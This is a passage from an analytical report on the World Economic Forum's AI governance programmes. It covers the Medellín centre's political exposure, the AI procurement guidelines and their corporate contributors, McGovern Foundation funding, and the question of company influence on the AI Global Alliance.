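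The same closeness makes it harder for a centre to criticise its host. A centre inside a ministry can advise on an AI law, but it risks its budget if it publicly opposes one. In Rwanda, the Gates grant gives the centre income from outside the ministry, which might allow it more freedom. But the grant also ties much of the centre's work to the donor's priorities until about September 2028.

Elections are a further risk to the centres. In Ruta N's report, María Fernanda Galeano Rojo, Medellín's secretary of economic development, writes that the city won its centre in 2016 and "recovered" it in 2024, when Federico Gutiérrez returned as mayor. She also signed the resolution that funded the centre in 2025.

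Other records support only part of this account. The centre opened in 2019, according to Ruta N's *Retos de la Cuarta Revolución Industrial* (2019), and C4IR did not exist anywhere before 2017. The centre was still one of Ruta N's directorates in December 2023, at the end of the previous mayor's term. If it did stop work, the gap may have lasted less than a year, and the records do not show who was responsible.

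The relaunch coincided with a change in the centre's backers. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum listed Colombia's presidency and its ICT ministry as partners. The 2026 list for Medellín includes the mayor's office, business groups and many companies, but no national ministry. The centre once had support from both national and city government, but now appears to rely much more on the city.

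Ruta N's managers had already seen the danger of relying on the city's yearly decisions. According to Ruta N's presentation, they called for a stronger budget and more independence for the agency in November 2019, as they prepared to hand over to a new administration. They estimated that its plans for 2020 to 2023 would need 399 billion pesos, and wanted the city's finance department to transfer money directly in the first quarter of the year. A 2012 rule already reserved at least 7% of the ordinary surpluses that EPM paid the city for science and innovation, with Ruta N in charge of spending it. The rule gives Ruta N, the centre's host, some protection, but doesn't guarantee the centre any money. In 2025 the city approved the centre's money in July, for work that had to be finished by December.

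## What the Forum's programme documents show about its AI work

Companies contribute to the Forum's AI work largely through their employees' work. Programme documents from 2019 to 2026 name dozens of company employees who wrote, advised on or reviewed the Forum's recommendations, but give a monetary value for almost none of this work, so they are better evidence of who took part than of who paid. The largest known gifts to the Forum's own AI programmes came from a charity, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and probably totalled about $1 million.

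### How the AI platform worked

In 2018 AI was one of nine technology portfolios at C4IR. By August 2019 the Forum had named the AI portfolio "Shaping the Future of Technology Governance: Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", according to *Shaping the Future Of Technology Governance* (2019), a blog's copy of what appears to be the Forum's description. The portfolio brought companies, governments and others together to design and test rules for AI.

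Permanent staff in San Francisco, led by Kay Firth-Butterfield, ran the platform. Fellows worked with them on particular projects, and a wider group of outside experts took part in interviews and workshops for each project. Governments and other organisations then piloted the results. Across the whole C4IR network, fellows made up more than 50 of the 200 technology and policy staff, according to the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2021-2022* (2022).

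A Global AI Council, one of six technology councils that the World Economic Forum inaugurated on 29 May 2019, advised the platform. Its co-chairs were Brad Smith, president of Microsoft, and Kai-Fu Lee, head of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures. VentureBeat reported that members included IBM, the start-up Element AI, the engineers' association IEEE, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI) and ministers from the United Kingdom, Colombia and the United Arab Emirates. The Forum had already presented the council at Davos that January. The business figures named then included the head of Tencent and senior executives from Salesforce and Accenture, according to Pandaily's *World Economic Forum Establishes “A.I. Council”* (2019).

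The councils were to find gaps in the rules for new technologies and give C4IR strategic guidance on its projects and pilots, according to the Forum's announcement, which The Blockchain republished. The announcement mentions no power to approve or block a report. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, recommended up to $50,000 for a workshop on economic policy that the AI council hosted and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley helped to develop.

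### Guidelines for governments that buy AI

C4IR projects had four phases: scoping, framework development, pilot and scaling up. The platform's guidelines for governments buying AI went through all four.

Scoping meant defining the problem, which was that many officials had little experience of buying AI and worried about bias, privacy and systems whose workings they could not inspect. The Forum argued in *AI Procurement in a Box* (2020) that clear guidelines could help governments overcome their reluctance and "open new markets for companies".

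Developing the framework took about ten months. The platform's staff worked with the British government's Office for AI and with Deloitte, Salesforce and the data software firm Splunk, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government to test AI procurement guidelines*. They released the guidelines in September 2019 (VentureBeat, 2019), and the Forum published the toolkit in June 2020.

The toolkit has five lead authors, only one of whom, Eddan Katz, was a permanent member of the Forum's staff. Sabine Gerdon was a fellow from the Office for AI, Julián Torres Santeli a fellow from Deloitte Canada and Emilie LeGrand a student fellow from McGill University. Gordon Morrison was Splunk's director of government affairs for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The Forum also thanks 38 contributors, grouped here by employer:

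| Employer | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Companies | 17 |
| techUK, a trade association for technology companies | 2 |
| Governments and other public bodies | 13 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 2 |
| Research institutes, universities and non-profits | 4 |

Businesses supplied half of the contributors. Five came from Splunk, four from the patent search company XLPAT, three from Deloitte and two from Salesforce. Google Cloud, the bank BBVA and the law firm Baker McKenzie supplied one each. A separate list of acknowledgements names four British officials who helped steer the work.

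The main pilot took place in the United Kingdom. The Food Standards Agency and the business department tested the guidelines, according to the World Economic Forum's *Pilot*. The toolkit also credits teams from the Department for Transport, the Home Office, a defence laboratory and local governments with supporting the testing. Bahrain agreed in July 2019 to run its own pilot, as Data Centre Solutions' *UK and Bahrain pilot AI procurement guidelines across government* reported.

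The Food Standards Agency and the Better Regulation Executive, a unit of the business department, each had two people among the contributors, so the British testers were not independent of the project. Their pilots could show whether officials found the guidelines usable, but officials who had no part in the drafting might have found them harder to follow.

In the scaling-up phase, other governments adopted or adapted the toolkit. By September 2022 the World Economic Forum had reported pilots in Bahrain, Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. The affiliate centre in Brazil had also published a second version after trials in São Paulo's subway and a hospital.

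### The Global AI Action Alliance and the McGovern gift

On 28 January 2021 the Forum launched the Global AI Action Alliance, with more than 100 companies, governments, charities and other organisations, to speed up the adoption of trustworthy AI. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, and Vilas Dhar, the president of the McGovern Foundation, co-chaired its steering committee, according to the Forum's *Media Fact Sheet and FAQ Global AI Action Alliance* (2021). Other members came from the OECD, UNESCO and the International Trade Union Confederation.

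The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for the alliance with $500,000 from a $40 million fund for AI and data projects, VentureBeat reported. The foundation's record of a grant for C4IR's AI programme and the launch of the alliance shows no amount. A separate list of its awards, *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI*, includes $500,000 in "continued support" for the alliance.

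These are probably two grants. The list of awards has no date, but it mentions research on "foundation models", a term Stanford researchers introduced in August 2021, seven months after the launch. If VentureBeat's figure for the first grant is right, the foundation gave about $1 million in all. That is less than 3% of the restricted funds the Forum counted as income in the year to June 2021 alone.

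The foundation also helped lead the programme it was funding, with Dhar as co-chair. Dhar said that the alliance would help to inform the foundation's own grantmaking, according to Cheney (2021), in *New alliance aims to draw unheard voices into ethical AI conversation*.

### From the AI platform to the AI Global Alliance

The platform's name went out of use between September 2022 and September 2023. The Forum still used the full name in its annual report of 7 September 2022, which credits the platform with a framework for police use of facial recognition and a set of principles for quantum computing. The C4IR chapter of the World Economic Forum's *Annual Report 2022-2023*, published on 6 September 2023, refers only to "AI work streams". The Forum may have merged the platform with its other digital work, since Cathy Li was Head of AI, Data and Metaverse before taking over the Centre for AI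 Excellence, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cathy Li*.

The Forum launched a new main programme on AI, the AI Governance Alliance, in June 2023, after a summit on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content). IBM and Accenture were "knowledge partners" in the alliance, according to the Technical University of Munich, one of whose professors took part. A knowledge partner typically contributes research and staff time to the Forum's reports. The alliance began with three working groups, on safe systems, responsible applications, and governance and regulation.

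The Forum has since renamed it the AI Global Alliance. The old name was still in use in 2025, when a profile on the policy website Digital Watch, *World Economic Forum*, gave the alliance more than 600 members from over 460 organisations. The Forum now publishes two counts. *About the AI Global Alliance* gives 603 members from more than 500 organisations, while *AI Global Alliance* gives more than 1,200 individual members and 600 organisations. The lower count is probably out of date, because it is so close to the 2025 figure.

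The alliance belongs to the Centre for AI Excellence, so Li oversees it. The Paris affiliate centre, which the World Economic Forum (2025) announced as the European Centre for AI Excellence, is separate despite its similar name.

The World Economic Forum's *Initiatives* lists seven working groups. Two of them, on advanced AI systems and on governance, deal mainly with safety or regulation. The others cover the use of AI in industry, companies built around AI, energy, regional competitiveness and MINDS, a programme that recognises successful uses of AI. In 2023 two of the three groups dealt with safety or regulation, so the balance has moved towards adoption. Most of the seven reports the alliance published in the first half of 2026 are also about using AI or investing in it.

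### What companies give besides fees

Fellows are probably the most valuable of these contributions. An employer that sends a fellow normally keeps paying the salary, although the procurement toolkit does not give the terms. Three of the AI fellows it names came from companies (Deloitte, Salesforce and BBVA). At the Forum's average staff cost in 2025, about CHF 195,000 a year, three full-time fellows would cost CHF 585,000 a year, at least as much as the McGovern Foundation's first reported grant. Part-time fellows would cost less.

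The same method gives nearly CHF 10 million a year for the network's 50 fellows in 2022. Companies contributed at most this much through fellows, and probably far less, because governments and universities also sent fellows, many of whom worked on subjects other than AI.

Companies also contribute expertise. When the Global AI Action Alliance began, IBM offered members its approach to AI ethics, the structure it used to review its own AI projects, and advice from its consultants. IBM did not publish a value for this help. The offer could also benefit IBM, since organisations that adopt its methods may later buy its services.

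In the procurement project, public bodies seem to have supplied most of the staff time and sites for the pilots. Companies play a larger part in programmes such as MINDS. They provide their own AI projects as examples for the Forum to publicise, and receive recognition in return.

Some companies pay directly for a Forum programme in addition to their annual fee. The Forum says that in the year to June 2023, the 11 founding members of a project on cybersecurity in the electricity industry agreed to fund a dedicated team at the Forum. The AI programme documents record no such arrangement, though a group of companies could pay for AI work in the same way.

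### Whether companies shape the recommendations

Critics of the Forum argue that the companies that pay it also shape its advice to governments. They say that rules a software company helped to write reach ministers under the name of a not-for-profit foundation, and so look more neutral than they are. Companies have held leading positions in each of the Forum's main AI programmes, which supports part of this charge.

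| Body | From companies | From elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Council, 2019 | Both co-chairs; members include IBM and Element AI | Ministers, IEEE, Future of Life Institute |
| Global AI Action Alliance, 2021 | One co-chair, from IBM | One co-chair, from the McGovern Foundation; OECD, UNESCO, trade unions |
| AI Global Alliance | 10 of 15 steering committee members | Three ministers, two academics |

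The World Economic Forum's list of current committee members includes executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta, IBM, Salesforce and Qualcomm, and two from Google. The executives from OpenAI and Meta, and one from Google, run their company's global affairs department, which deals with governments. The committee has no member from a charity or trade union, although the Forum says the alliance brings together industry, government, universities and civil society. The list may be slightly out of date, because it gives Orit Gadiesh's former title at Bain.

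The Forum's strongest reply is that its membership is mixed. This is more convincing for the procurement guidelines, where public bodies supplied a third of the contributors and one of the lead authors, than for the current steering committee. In 2021 Dhar defended including technology companies by arguing that a shared table changes "the power dynamic between the elite and the marginalized". That argument is weaker for the steering committee because no group on it speaks for the marginalised.

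The toolkit also includes a disclaimer that its opinions may not match those of every organisation involved. This protects a participant that disagrees with a recommendation, but it doesn't show that the Forum reached its conclusions independently. Internal review of partners and projects would be a better safeguard if outsiders carried it out. However, the Forum assigns review of the alliance's reports to the steering committee, two-thirds of whose members are company executives.

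It is harder to establish whether companies used these positions to change the recommendations. One test is to compare the advice in the procurement guidelines with the interests of the companies involved, because some of it suits them and some does not. The Forum advises governments to talk to suppliers "early and frequently" and to let them comment on the criteria for judging bids. It also tells governments that AI projects need experience in managing change and familiarity with public organisations, expertise that Deloitte sells. For further reading, it links to Google Cloud's tools for explaining AI decisions and cites a Deloitte article on building data teams.

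Other advice would reduce a large supplier's power. The Forum recommends open standards and royalty-free licences so that a government can change supplier. It also says that governments should be able to reverse-engineer an obsolete system to maintain it without the original seller, and that early meetings with suppliers should be open to all interested companies. Overall, the guidelines favour a bigger market for AI in government, which would benefit the whole industry, but they do not clearly favour the companies that helped to write them.

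The similarity between Krishna's views on AI risk and the Forum's is weak evidence that IBM influenced the Forum. At the launch of the 2021 alliance, Krishna argued for light regulation where the risk from AI is small and heavier regulation where it is large. The Forum's toolkit for buying AI had recommended a similar approach seven months earlier. None of the toolkit's lead authors or named contributors worked for IBM, and one of the models for the toolkit was a Canadian government directive with four levels of risk.

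The move towards adoption since 2023 fits the critics' argument better, because most companies on the steering committee sell AI or the chips and services that support it. But governments also have their own reasons to want adoption. The ministers on the committee represent Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all want AI to help their economies grow. Company influence is a likely cause of the change, but probably not the only one.

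Lists of authors and contributors show that a company took part and, when they give job titles, what kind of employee it sent, but not who wrote a particular recommendation, whose objections the Forum rejected or whether a contributor's employer paid a partner's fee. Earlier drafts of the procurement guidelines, with the comments that Splunk, Deloitte and the British government made on them, would be much stronger evidence, but the published toolkit contains neither.
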